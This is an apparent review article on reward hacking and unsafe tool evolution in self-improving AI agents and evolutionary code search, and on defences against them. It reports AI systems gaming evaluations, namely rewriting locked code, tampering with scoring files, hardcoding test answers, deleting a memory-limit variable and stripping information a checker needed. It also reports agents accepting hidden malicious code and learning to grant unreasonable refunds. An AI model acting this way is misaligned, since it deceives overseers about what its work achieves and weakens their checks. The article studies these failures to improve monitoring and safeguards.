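One program was about as good as an existing method and the other was far worse, but the exploit had hidden the 41-point difference between them. Once a program returns every token, its ranking of them no longer affects its score, so selection can't improve the ranking. The edit looks like an ordinary programming mistake, and nothing in the paper suggests that the model intended to cheat.

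The second failure came in a longer search of 1,500 iterations. This time the researchers had marked only the formula that scores the tokens as editable, and they used a comment to tell the model not to change the code that picks the final tokens. At iteration 1073, the best program scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of tokens, close to the 91.2 scored by the researchers' own best program.

At iteration 1264, a new best program appeared with a score of 95.6. Inspection showed that an edit had rewritten code that was supposed to be locked and dropped the same short piece as before. The evaluator in this run didn't enforce the right output length either. The exploit replaced the legitimate program as the search's best result, so anyone who took the final result without checking it would have received a program that compressed nothing. Poudel and colleagues discarded it and reported the program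 from iteration 1073 instead. Two of their three searches stalled, so the 90.7 comes from a single run.

### Limits on what a candidate may change

The marks had no effect because OpenEvolve didn't enforce them. Its standard prompt didn't mention them, and the code that applied the model's edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. Earlier in the same search, another edit had cut a data structure outside the editable part from 22 fields to 5. Poudel and colleagues propose adding a sentence to the prompt and rejecting any edit outside the marks. The rejection takes about ten lines of code. They also want the evaluator to reject outputs that have the wrong length or keep everything.

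Cheng and colleagues compared three evolutionary systems on computer systems problems and found that full rewrites led to more frequent and subtler reward hacking than limited edits. They give examples but no rates. One task was to place language models on processors without exceeding the processors' memory. A full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The program then caught the resulting error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. In a task about sending data between cloud providers, a rewritten program appeared to cut costs by 90% because it left out some of the data.

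Cheng and colleagues argue that limited edits would have protected the memory limit, because the limit could sit outside the editable part. But that example also ran on OpenEvolve, where edits could escape the editable part, at least in the version Poudel and colleagues used. Limited edits probably still help, since a model that changes ten lines is less likely to disturb a limit elsewhere than one that rewrites the whole file. Over thousands of edits, though, a small chance of disturbing it can add up. Before a long run, developers can check that the restriction works by submitting a change to code outside the editable part and seeing whether the system rejects it.

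Even enforced limits can't make up for a missing requirement in the task. In another of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the program had to balance work across a language model's components, called experts. It achieved a good balance by giving 97% of them no weight. Restricting edits wouldn't have helped, because the program was supposed to change the balancing rule. The researchers instead required at least one working copy of every expert.

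For the same reason, limiting edits too strictly can defeat the purpose of the search. Cheng and colleagues recommend first moving out of the program any code that shouldn't change, then starting with small edits and switching to full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

### Hiding the checks

Hiding the scoring code from a model should make it harder for the model to write an exploit. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that modifies itself. They wanted the agent to fix a fault in which the language model writes text that looks like a tool call and its result when no tool has run. The score went up to 2, and the researchers hid the functions that checked for the fault.

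One lineage made real progress and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it hadn't fixed the fault. It had removed information the checker needed to detect the fault, despite an instruction to leave that information in place. Zhang and colleagues report that exploits were more frequent when the agent could see the checking functions, but they don't say by how much.

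Hiding the checks therefore seems to help, but the search can still find a gap in them without reading their code, because each candidate's score reveals a little about what the evaluator rewards. In this case the checker also relied on records that the agent's own code produced. A record of tool calls kept by the surrounding program, which the agent can't edit, would have been much harder to disturb.

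Hidden test cases are a more common form of the same idea. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared how well hidden test cases, model judges and checks for edited files detect reward hacking. It gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with a test script and test cases that the agent could read and change. It held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. The main comparison used OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, with models from 2025.

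Human reviewers checked the solutions that at least one method flagged. On the 145 problems with sound tests, blatant cheating was rare. Codex wrote known test answers into its program on one problem, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on none. Claude Code also wrote 30 solutions that used a shortcut, such as always returning 0 for large inputs. The researchers class these as undesirable but not clear reward hacking.

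Another nine problems had faulty tests, which could reject a correct answer. Here the agents wrote in the known answers much more often: four times for Codex, three for Claude Code and two for Gemini CLI. On some of these problems, a legitimate program had almost no chance of passing. A faulty evaluator can therefore push a search towards exploits by rejecting legitimate programs, and fixing the tests may help more than adding a detector.

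The three detection methods performed quite differently:

- **Hidden tests** caught both solutions that passed the visible tests by using known answers on the problems with sound tests. But of the six Claude Code shortcuts that passed the visible tests, three passed the hidden ones too. The hidden tests also raised a false alarm on four honest solutions, each of which had failed a single hidden case.
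- **File checks** mostly found harmless changes. Gemini CLI deleted the test script in six runs, but its solution was correct each time. The researchers think that it had learned to clean up after itself.
- **Model judges** did best. GPT-5 missed no reward hacking on the problems with sound tests and raised one false alarm. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on them, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases. On the nine problems with faulty tests, GPT-5 made four errors, though many of those cases were debatable.

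The judges' results are based on only 12 confirmed exploits among 308 solutions. A judge that misses one exploit in ten would still catch all 12 about 28% of the time, so the sample is too small to distinguish a good judge from an excellent one. People also didn't review every unflagged solution, so any exploits that all the methods missed may not have been counted.

*EvilGenie* tests agents that solve one problem at a time, without selection over generations. Some of its difficulties matter less in an evolutionary search. For example, a few agents wrote some of the known answers into their programs and still failed the visible tests, and a search would be unlikely to favour such programs. Shortcuts that pass both sets of tests matter more, because a search would keep them and build on them.

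### What the remedies achieve and cost

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the output | Exposed two scores of 95.6 that were really 68.2 and 27.0 | Very little computing, but someone has to think of the rule | Gaps that nobody foresaw |
| An evaluator that the candidate can't edit | Cut tampering from 50% of runs to none | 25% to 31% more running time | Use of the test data, and faults in the evaluator itself |
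| Hidden tests | Caught both cases of known answers, but only half of the shortcuts | More test cases, and some false alarms | Shortcuts that also work on the hidden tests |
| Separate inspection by a model | Flagged 7.8% and 16.6% of a strong model's candidates | About a quarter fewer candidates | Unknown, because nobody measured its errors |

The obvious first step is to set rules for the output. In circle packing, for example, the total area of the circles can't exceed the area of the unit square, so the sum of 26 radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. This rule would reject a score of 10 billion but not a false claim of 2.64. To catch the false claim, the evaluator has to check directly that the circles don't overlap or cross the edge.

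How the evaluator handles a program that breaks a rule also matters. Poudel and colleagues treat a list of the wrong length as invalid output and don't give it a quality score. If the evaluator only subtracted points, a program could still win by gaining more from the exploit than it lost to the penalty.

The figures for the protected evaluator come from *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026). The researchers had agents improve small machine-learning programs for judging credit risk, classifying images and recognising sentiment. The agents could edit every file, including the code that reported the score. In the protected version, the researchers computed the score with a clean copy of the scoring code stored elsewhere, so an agent could still change its own copy but not affect the result.

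The agents changed the scoring code in half of the unprotected runs, although nobody had told them to. Protection kept tampering from ever affecting the score, but the median run took 25% to 31% longer, partly because of the extra trusted checks. When Atinafu and Cohen used an agent that changed nothing, protection from both tampering and data leaks added only about 2% to the running time, so most of the extra time depends on what the agent does.

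The 50% figure isn't a good estimate for other systems. Both models were fairly small open ones, and the study counts any change to the scoring file as an attempt, whatever the reason. Both models also had the same rate and ran two types of agent equally often, so one type may account for nearly all the tampering. The effect of protection is more convincing, because a clean copy of the scoring file works however often agents edit the other copy.

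Protecting the evaluator doesn't stop a program from reading the test answers. Atinafu and Cohen wrote scripted attacks that changed the scoring code and others that read the test data. When only the evaluator was protected, the attacks on the test data still succeeded every time. Blocking access to the test data stopped those attacks but left the scoring code open to changes. Only the two measures together stopped both kinds of attack. The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, so the only evidence about that kind of attack comes from the scripted ones.

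Neither measure would have caught the programs that kept every token, at least in the first failure, because those programs left the scoring code alone and used no test answers. Catching them required a rule for the output. In the second failure, a clean copy of the locked code would also have worked.

### Inspecting a program before it becomes a parent

Vesper tries to limit the spread of exploits by having a separate agent read each candidate's code after scoring. The agent judges whether the code solves the problem or exploits the evaluator, and a flagged candidate can't become a parent. Ishibashi and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as the inspector in every experiment. The table shows circle-packing results, with candidate counts averaged over two runs and the best valid score from either run.

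| Model that wrote the programs | Candidates, without → with inspection | Flagged | Best valid score, without → with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 452 → 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 → 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex with a database of past attempts | 742 → 568 | 16.6% | 2.63599 → 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 110 → 101 | 0% | 2.63586 → 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini with the database | 90 → 87 | 0% | 2.63598 → 2.61232 |

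Every run had the same token budget, so inspection left fewer tokens for new candidates. With the stronger model, it raised the tokens used per candidate by about 30%. That model's scores with inspection were equal in one setting and slightly lower in the other, although Ishibashi and colleagues say that inspection improved its results. With the weaker model, inspection found nothing and the scores were lower, though with two runs per setting the differences could easily be chance.

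The comparison may also slightly understate the benefit of inspection. In the runs without it, the researchers removed only scores above 3, so an exploit with a believable score could have stayed in. Circle packing also makes the worst exploits unusually easy to catch afterwards. Inspection could help much more on a task where nobody knows the highest possible score, such as making a program faster.

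Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit the score more often. Both the inspector's findings and the scores from runs without inspection support this. In the uninspected runs, the stronger model got some impossible scores, while the weaker model's highest scores were all believable. But the finding comes from two models on one task, and other studies suggest the opposite. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which describes how a model learned machine-learning engineering through reinforcement learning, reports more reward hacking in the smaller models. On hard tasks, some of them shuffled the sample answers and submitted those.

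In *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable, but there was no clear trend across all developers. Gabor and colleagues point out that the test problems stayed the same, so stronger models may have had less reason to cheat on them and may still cheat on harder ones. This could reconcile some of the findings, since weak models may cheat because they can't solve the task, while strong models may find gaps that weak ones would miss. It would therefore be unwise to expect stronger models alone to put an end to cheating.

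### When the inspector is a model

With an inspector, a program needs both a high score and the inspector's approval to be selected. A search can still find programs that get both without doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that one evolutionary search for prompts that break a chatbot's safeguards also found prompts that fooled the model scoring them, although a judge that compared answers was harder to fool than one that scored each answer separately.

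Small error rates matter more in a long search than in a one-off review. Suppose an inspector has a 5% chance of missing each exploit, independently of the others. If a run produces 26 exploits, about the number that Vesper flagged without the database, the chance that the inspector misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%. With 92 exploits, about the number flagged with the database, the chance is over 99%. A single missed exploit may then supply most of the parents of later programs. Its descendants probably share whatever misled the inspector, so later inspections are likely to miss them too.

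False alarms also matter, because the most valuable program in a search may look strange enough that a cautious inspector could reject it. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often their inspector missed exploits or raised false alarms. A developer could estimate both error rates by testing the inspector on known exploits from earlier searches and on unusual programs that people have confirmed are legitimate.

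Inspection can also happen before the search begins. The AlphaEvolve users in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* had a critique agent that checked the evaluator for common gaps, using a list that AlphaEvolve's developers had built up. The agent found some gaps before any candidate ran, which wastes much less work than finding them after a thousand candidates. Even so, new exploits commonly appeared during the search.

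A model inspector is therefore most useful after the checks that don't depend on judgment. Fixed rules can reject impossible outputs, and scoring with a clean copy of the evaluator can keep tampering from affecting the result. The inspector then has fewer exploits to catch, and its mistakes do less damage. It also seems sensible to keep its explanations out of the prompts for new candidates, because the model would learn from them what to hide.

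A person can review each program that sets a new record, because there are few of them. If 1,500 candidates arrived in random order, only about eight would set a record. A real search improves over time, so it will produce more, but still far fewer than 1,500. Poudel and colleagues found both of their exploits by looking closely at a record that seemed too good. For the spreadsheet loader, opening a few of the tables that a new best version returns would immediately show that it was returning every cell.

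## How unsafe tools arise, persist and can be kept out

A tool can do its intended task well, without exploiting any gap in its evaluator, and still be unsafe. Suppose the spreadsheet loader also unpacks workbooks from compressed archives, putting each file in whatever folder the archive specifies. It passes its tests because the test archives all specify safe folders. Months later, someone sends the worker an archive that specifies a system folder, and the loader overwrites a file that the computer needs.

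*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term misevolution for self-improvement that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful results. It can happen without an attacker, because an agent can create a weakness itself during ordinary work. It can also appear long after a safety test, because the agent keeps changing. The researchers examined agents' models, memory, tools and workflows, and found problems in all four.

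In the memory test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B repaired software for three rounds and took notes on the strategies it used. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code without these notes and 54.4% with them, although the notes came from ordinary repairs. The prompt also told the agent to learn from the notes, so measuring the effect of their content would require a comparison with unrelated text of the same length. Skill files may carry a similar risk because an agent reads them in the same way.

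### Four routes to harm

| Route | Everyday example | What someone would find by reading the code |
|---|---|---|
| A tool with a flaw | A tool for unpacking archives lets a stranger's file overwrite others on the computer | The flaw, if they know what to look for |
| A sound tool reused where it is unsafe | An agent shares an event poster through a public link, then shares a confidential report the same way | Nothing wrong |
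| Hidden malicious code from outside | An agent adopts a free photo organiser that also sends saved passwords to a stranger | The hidden code, if they read all of it |
| A harmful combination of harmless tools | One tool looks up customers' addresses, another posts messages publicly, and the agent passes the output of one to the other | Nothing wrong in either tool |

The public link example comes from one of five pairs of everyday tasks that Shao and colleagues wrote to show how reusing a tool can go wrong. In another pair, an agent uses a syncing tool to make a test folder identical to a development folder, then has to update one database settings file in a live system. If it reuses the tool, it could delete every other settings file there. A third tool removes near-duplicate photos and keeps the newest of each. That is reasonable for a messy photo collection, but on a clinic's shared drive,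 two nearly identical images may be scans of one patient taken a month apart, and the tool could delete the earlier scan.

In one of these cases, described in detail by the researchers, an agent wrote a tool that used a fixed list to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. The agent later reused the tool on medical records, where it left in each patient's age and postal code. If 20,000 people share a postal code and are spread evenly over 80 ages and two sexes, only 125 of them fit any one combination, and the time of a clinic appointment could easily narrow that to one person.

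### When agents reuse their own tools

For the main experiment, Shao and colleagues built an agent that follows the design of Alita, the general-purpose assistant that packages its own scripts as tools. They wrote 25 test cases, each consisting of two similar tasks and targeting a different type of security flaw.

The first task is harmless and gives the agent a reason to write a tool, for example to unpack an archive into a given folder. The second is almost the same, but the archive may contain a path such as ../etc/passwd. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so a tool that doesn't check paths would write outside the intended folder and could overwrite the file that lists a Linux computer's users. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the trajectory, along with examples of flawed code, and judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely. If it hadn't, Gemini attributed the problem to either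 the stored tool or the way the agent used it.

| Model | Unsafe outcomes | Because of a flawed tool | Because of unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
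| Mean | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

The paper's introduction puts the rate at "over 76%", but 76% is the highest of the eight results.

With 25 test cases, each case counts for four percentage points, so the range from 56% to 76% is a difference of only five cases, too few to rank the models. The model with the safest result was also the judge. That may be a coincidence, but a model could miss the same flaws when judging that it misses when programming.

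These percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every case to expose a flaw. They also promised the agent, in its instructions, a reward for creating helpful tools and $1,000,000 for a correct solution, and gave it no warning about security. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write safer code.

The experiment also does not show how much danger the library adds. An agent without a stored tool would have written new code for the second task, and that code might have had the same flaw. To measure the library's effect, the researchers would have to run the second task with and without the tool saved from the first task.

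In nearly half of the unsafe outcomes, the judge rated the stored tool as sound, and the agent had typically left out a security check in the steps around it. Even a perfect scan of every new tool would therefore have left unsafe outcomes in about 31% of the cases, unless the agent also changed how it used its tools.

### Harmless parts that combine badly

The category of unsafe use covers both reuse in the wrong setting and bad combinations, so these results don't show how common bad combinations are. The clearest evidence about combinations comes from the workflow test. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a system that searches for better arrangements of an agent's steps, to improve an agent's performance on programming exercises. The winning arrangement wrote three answers separately and combined them in a final selection step. Nothing in it looks dangerous, but the agent's refusal rate for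 malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Simple arithmetic could explain most of that drop. Suppose each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step prefers any working answer to a refusal. The agent then refuses only if all three answers are refusals. If the answers are independent, this happens

0.363³ = 4.8%

of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. The close match may be partly luck, because the same model wrote all three answers with little randomness, so they were probably similar. The researchers also found that the last step favoured more detailed answers. In one case it chose code that really contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

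Adding a safety reminder to the selection step raised refusals to only 13.1%. These parts were steps in a workflow, but tools could combine in the same way. A tool that retries a failed request is useful, and so is one that switches to another model when the first gives no answer. Together they could resend a request until some model complies, even when it should refuse.

### Malicious code from outside

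Agents such as Alita also search for existing code on GitHub, a public site where programmers share projects. Shao and colleagues tested whether a model would notice malicious code in a project before turning the project into a tool. They took harmful code from an existing test collection and had Qwen3-Coder-480B hide it in eight popular projects, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This produced 371 infected versions. The hidden code could look like an ordinary routine for logging or caching.

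Each of the six models received infected projects, each as one long text, and had to package them as tools. Qwen3-235B refused most often, turning down 27 of the 371 projects (7.3%). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B refused one each, and the average refusal rate across the six models was 2.9%.

The instructions made success unlikely. They were to read mainly the project's readme file, which describes what the project does, and to use the code only "for reference and for check". A model that followed them closely would skim the code, which contained the danger. The instructions also didn't mention refusal as an option.

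The count of refusals may be somewhat too high, though. In this test, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the model had noticed a security issue or included any security measure in its tool, so a model could have received credit for adding a routine safety check without noticing the malicious code. All 371 versions also come from eight projects, so a model that overlooks code in one version will probably overlook it in many similar ones.

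### Newer models

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on 11 models available by the end of January 2026. Some of them had worked on the earlier paper, so this isn't an independent replication.

Unsafe reuse ranged from 24% with GPT-5.2 to 56% with Gemini 3 Pro and averaged 43%. This average isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65.5%, because the two studies counted differently. In the newer study, the agent could choose from the three stored tools whose descriptions best matched the task. A run counted as unsafe only if the agent reused a stored tool and the outcome was unsafe. If the agent ignored the library and wrote new code with the same flaw, the run didn't count as unsafe, so an agent could get a better score just by reusing fewer tools.

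Liu and colleagues report that the rate was zero for every model before the agents began to evolve. It was zero by definition, because an agent without a library has no stored tool to reuse, so it doesn't show that the agents were safe before.

Without a warning, the newer models accepted between 82% and 95% of infected projects, with an average of 90%, compared with 97% in the earlier test. Part of this small improvement may come from the setup, because this time the agent had to search for a project and try to use it, and a stronger model did the judging.

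### Whether a useful, unsafe tool can leave the library

In an ordinary agent, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page does its damage within one session, and a reset removes it. Lin and colleagues point out that a self-evolving agent may turn the instruction into a tool, which stays in the library without further effort from the attacker. They also claim that once a dangerous tool enters a library and proves useful, it persists through every later generation. They call this capability monotonicity and describe the result as an irreversible ratchet.

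Unsafe tools do not always persist. TEAL reverts changes that fail its reruns, TrackRL deletes skills when a collection grows too large, and a developer can delete any tool by hand. A later revision can also remove a flaw by chance, or a better tool can replace the unsafe one.

But these systems prune tools by whether they help, so a useful unsafe tool is kept. Suppose the loader raises the worker's success rate by 10 points and leaks data in one use out of 1,000. If every leak counts as a failed task, the loader's measured benefit falls from 10 points to 9.9. If the worker still gives the right answer after a leak, which seems more likely, the benefit stays at 10. More testing with this rule won't remove the loader, because the rule doesn't measure safety. Over 1,000 uses, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

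The claim is therefore reasonable for a library whose tools are judged only by their usefulness. It stops being true once developers add a rule that removes unsafe tools however useful they are. Such a rule is easy to write, but someone still has to find out which tools are unsafe.

Deleting a tool may not remove its code, either. If the system has merged the loader with another tool, the flaw survives in the merged version. An evolutionary archive may still contain the old loader as a possible parent. Other teams may have copied the library, as the TEAL researchers did when they used one library in three other programs. The need for the loader remains, so an agent that meets another awkward workbook may write a replacement with the same flaw. Rejecting new entries that closely resemble a deleted one, as TrackRL does, would help keep such replacements out.

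Lin and colleagues also rate the threats to self-evolving agents for each combination of five parts of an agent and five stages of its development. They rate 17 of the 25 combinations as critical, with no effective defence, and another seven as high. These ratings are their judgement, not measurements. In their case study of two open-source agents, attacks on the one designed around self-evolution persisted, and its security scanner stopped very few of them.

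### Safeguards at each stage

Shao and colleagues recommend all of the following safeguards, but for tools they tested only the first.

| Safeguard | What it would do for the loader | Tested for safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction before taking in outside code | Make the model look for hidden code in a downloaded parser | Yes, in two studies |
| Code scan before admission | Detect that the loader unpacks files anywhere | Partly, in a study of guardrail tools |
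| Fresh check at each reuse | Determine whether a loader written for public data suits medical records | Only as a general reminder |
| Limited permissions | Let the loader read one file and keep it off the network | No |
| Recorded origin | Identify the project that supplied the loader's code | No |
| Versions and rollback | Restore the loader from before a bad edit | No |

#### Safety instructions

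Shao and colleagues added an instruction to assess each project's safety and refuse to package anything unsafe. The refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69.0% with Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models could evidently recognise much of the hidden code when instructed to assess safety, but they still let through about three in ten infected projects.

Liu and colleagues tried a broader reminder on ten of their models, telling the agent to treat its own tools, reused tools and downloaded code as potentially unsafe.

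| Model | Infected projects accepted, without → with reminder | Unsafe reuse, without → with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% → 3% | 56% → 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% → 3% | 40% → 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% → 21% | 24% → 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 93% → 60% | 44% → 32% |
| Qwen3-Max | 94% → 65% | 44% → 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82% → 66% | 52% → 48% |
| Grok 4 | 94% → 70% | 48% → 32% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 88% → 83% | 32% → 32% |
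| Kimi K2 | 88% → 87% | 40% → 52% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89% → 89% | 52% → 44% |

The reminder worked very well on infected projects with two models, fairly well with a third and poorly with the other seven. A developer would have to test the reminder on the model that packages the tools. Much of the variation probably comes from how well each model can spot security problems in code, an ability that no instruction can supply.

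The reminder had much less effect on unsafe reuse, which fell on average from 43% to 35%, a difference of two cases in 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from accepting most infected projects to refusing nearly all of them, but it reused tools as unsafely as before. This is likely because the model can find hidden malicious code by reading the text, but can notice a flaw in an unpacking tool only if it imagines an archive designed to exploit it.

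The tests with infected projects include no clean ones, so they don't measure how often a warned model would refuse harmless code. That rate matters because most projects on GitHub are harmless. Suppose one project in 100 is infected, and a warned model refuses 97% of infected projects and 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 projects, it would refuse 97 infected ones and 495 clean ones. About five in six refusals would be mistakes, and developers might start to ignore its refusals.

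#### Scanning code before admission

A static scan examines code without running it and can detect known mistakes, such as unpacking an archive without checking the paths inside it. It won't flag a tool that creates public links, because the code works as intended. Shao and colleagues propose a scan for every new tool but didn't test one.

The closest test is *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It presents EVOLVE, a system that writes guardrail tools, small programs that decide whether another agent's planned action is safe. A model audits each guardrail's logic and checks it for ten types of security flaw, such as letting an outsider run commands or storing passwords as plain text. If a guardrail fails, the model tries up to three times to repair it, and EVOLVE discards it if no repair works.

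Four security researchers who hadn't worked on EVOLVE examined 360 guardrails sampled from before the repairs and 360 from after. They found flaws in 24% of the first group and 7% of the second. The model already had instructions to avoid all ten types of flaw when it wrote the guardrails, so instructions alone weren't enough to prevent them.

The auditing model still flagged 25 of the repaired guardrails and missed six that the human reviewers considered flawed. If EVOLVE discards the 25, as its rules require, about 2% of the rest contain a flaw. At that rate, a library of 84 guardrails, the size EVOLVE reached in one test, would have one or two flawed guardrails.

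This is good evidence that an audit removes many flaws, but its scope is narrow. The human reviewers used the same ten flaw types as the model, so both could have missed other types. The "independent" auditor is the same underlying model that writes the tools, given different instructions, so it may miss the same flaws in both roles. A conventional scanning program or a different model might catch other mistakes.

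#### Checking again at reuse

No scan at admission can cover every later use of a tool. Shao and colleagues therefore propose that a second model check each tool again in the context of the new task. They didn't test this either. The general reminder was a weaker version of this check because it left the decision to the agent doing the task. Its small effect therefore doesn't show that a separate check would fail.

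To be useful, the check must be based on what data the tool will handle and who will see the result. Whether the public-link tool is safe depends on the task, since it is safe for a poster but unsafe for a financial report. The extra token use seems acceptable for many tools. If a check took 200 tokens, the loader would save 1,000 tokens per sheet instead of 1,200, and it would break even after 20 sheets instead of 17. Developers could reduce the token use by recording the kinds of data on which a tool has passed its tests and requiring a check only for other kinds.

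#### Limiting what a tool can do

Restricting a tool's permissions can reduce the harm from flaws that nobody has found. The loader needs to read one file and return a table. If the surrounding system denies the loader network access, hidden code in it can't send the data anywhere. If the loader can write only to a temporary folder, a malicious archive can't overwrite system files.

Shao and colleagues recommend running all code that agents write in a sandbox with strict limits on files, network, memory and processor use, and having a person approve high-stakes operations. Their examples of such operations include writing files, which many agents do dozens of times in a task. If people have to approve every write, they will probably start approving without looking, so it seems better to require approval only for operations that are hard to undo.

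Preventing unsafe combinations of tools requires limits on the flow of data as well as on individual tools. For example, one tool may need permission to read customer addresses, and another may need permission to post publicly. Instead of removing either permission, the system could block public posts in any run that has already read confidential data. This would also block some legitimate posts, but nobody would have to predict which tools an agent will combine.

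These limits work only if the agent can't change them. Lin and colleagues warn that a system that can rewrite every part of itself can also optimise its safety checks. An agent might loosen a file restriction because the restriction made a task fail. The rules therefore belong in a part of the system that the agent can't edit, for the same reason that developers keep a clean copy of an evaluator.

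#### Recording origins and keeping old versions

A record of origin would list the source of a tool's code, the trajectories that prompted it and the tools the system merged into it. If a GitHub project turned out to be malicious, developers could then find every tool that contains its code. Shao and colleagues recommend a log that the agent can't alter. SKILL-KD's edit history reduced drift in written rules, which suggests that such records can be practical. The experiment didn't measure safety.

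To roll back an agent, developers need a saved version that they know to be safe. In a simulated customer-service job, Shao and colleagues tested an agent on ten requests after every ten rounds of work. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. With saved versions, developers could have restored the agent from round 50.

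Ten requests were enough to catch such a sudden change but would often miss a rarer problem. An agent that acts unsafely on 5% of requests has a 60% chance of passing all ten. Rolling back a tool also can't retrieve data it has already leaked.

### Guardrail tools that evolve

EVOLVE, the system with the audited guardrails, uses tool evolution itself as a safeguard. It receives a user's request and the actions that an agent plans to take, and it has to classify them as safe or unsafe. Its loop has four stages:

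1. **Generation.** A model looks for risks and decides whether they call for a guardrail. If they do, it writes a Python function that takes the request and the planned actions as text and returns either "risk" or "safe".
2. **Reuse.** The system looks in its library for guardrails that cover the same type of risk. If a similar one exists, a model merges the two.
3. **Audit.** EVOLVE runs the guardrail in a sandbox, or has a model simulate the run, and then checks the guardrail itself for flaws.
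4. **Refinement.** A model repairs flawed guardrails. It can also replace an unsafe plan with a safer one, such as putting a phone on the table instead of in the microwave.

A model then gives the final verdict, using the guardrail's result and the likely outcome of the planned actions. Guardrails that pass the audit go into the library.

Yang and colleagues compared EVOLVE with four other defences on three benchmarks, using four models. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unsafe cases caught (recall) with the share of warnings that were correct (precision):

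F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

EVOLVE scored between 0.87 and 0.92 and came first in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model. The abstract reports an average advantage of 22%. Its lead over the best competitor in each combination averages about 0.11 and ranges from 0.01 to 0.42. The largest leads are on AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless requests to agents, where several other methods missed most of the harmful requests.

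The contribution of the growing library is less clear. Removing the stage that retrieves and merges old guardrails lowered F1 on RJudge, a set of 571 records of agents at work, only from 0.91 to 0.89. Making EVOLVE choose from a fixed list of risks lowered it to 0.64. So most of the benefit on that benchmark came from analysing each case afresh rather than from building on old guardrails.

Another experiment suggests that the stored guardrails did not hold most of what EVOLVE had learned. Yang and colleagues froze the library that EVOLVE had built with GPT-4o on 252 RJudge cases, then gave it to GPT-4o for a second pass over the same cases. Accuracy was 78.2% with the frozen library and 62.7% without any guardrails. It had reached 94.4% during the original run, when EVOLVE could still write, merge and audit guardrails for each case. The two procedures also differ in other ways, which may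 explain part of the gap.

#### False alarms

The same experiment shows how often the guardrails block harmless actions. The reported precision and recall imply that 155 of the 252 cases were unsafe and 97 were safe.

| GPT-4o on 252 cases | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Without guardrails | 152 of 155 | 91 of 97 |
| With the frozen library | 153 of 155 | 53 of 97 |

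On its own, GPT-4o flagged almost everything, which explains why it caught so many of the unsafe cases. The library removed 38 false alarms but left more than half of the safe cases flagged, even though EVOLVE had used these same cases to build it. New cases might produce more false alarms. A worker with this guardrail would have to stop or ask for permission so often that its users might turn the guardrail off.

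The live system did much better. Its results with GPT-4o on all of RJudge imply that it flagged fewer than 10% of the safe cases. To get that performance, developers must pay for a new analysis of each request, instead of building a library once and running it cheaply.

In one test of EVOLVE's robustness, Yang and colleagues disguised 50 risky cases, for example by translating them or adding a persuasive argument. EVOLVE's accuracy stayed at 92% or higher in the results they give for three of the four disguises. But the test did not measure false alarms, because all 50 cases were risky and a guardrail that flagged every request would have scored 100%.

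#### Guardrails can drift too

Guardrails are tools, so repeated edits can make them worse. EVOLVE runs a merged guardrail on the current request, but its loop doesn't rerun the earlier requests that the old version handled correctly, so the merged version can lose coverage without anyone noticing.

The paper's own example of an improved guardrail contains such a loss. The guardrail looks for attempts to read confidential files. Suppose a user tells an agent "show me the password file" and the agent plans to run "less password.txt", using a common command for displaying a file. The first version of the guardrail flags this because "less" is on its list of commands and the request mentions a password. The improved version covers many more commands and types of data, but it first checks for eight words, including "read", "open" and "cat". "Less" isn't one of them, so the guardrail returns "safe"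 without reaching its longer list, which does include "less".

The audit is poor at catching this kind of mistake. It covers the code's logic as well as the ten types of flaw, but the logic looks reasonable to a reader who doesn't try that particular command. A guardrail can also err in the opposite direction, gradually blocking more harmless work if each edit adds words that count as suspicious. EVOLVE receives no correct answers during its loop, so it has no direct way to learn that a verdict was wrong.

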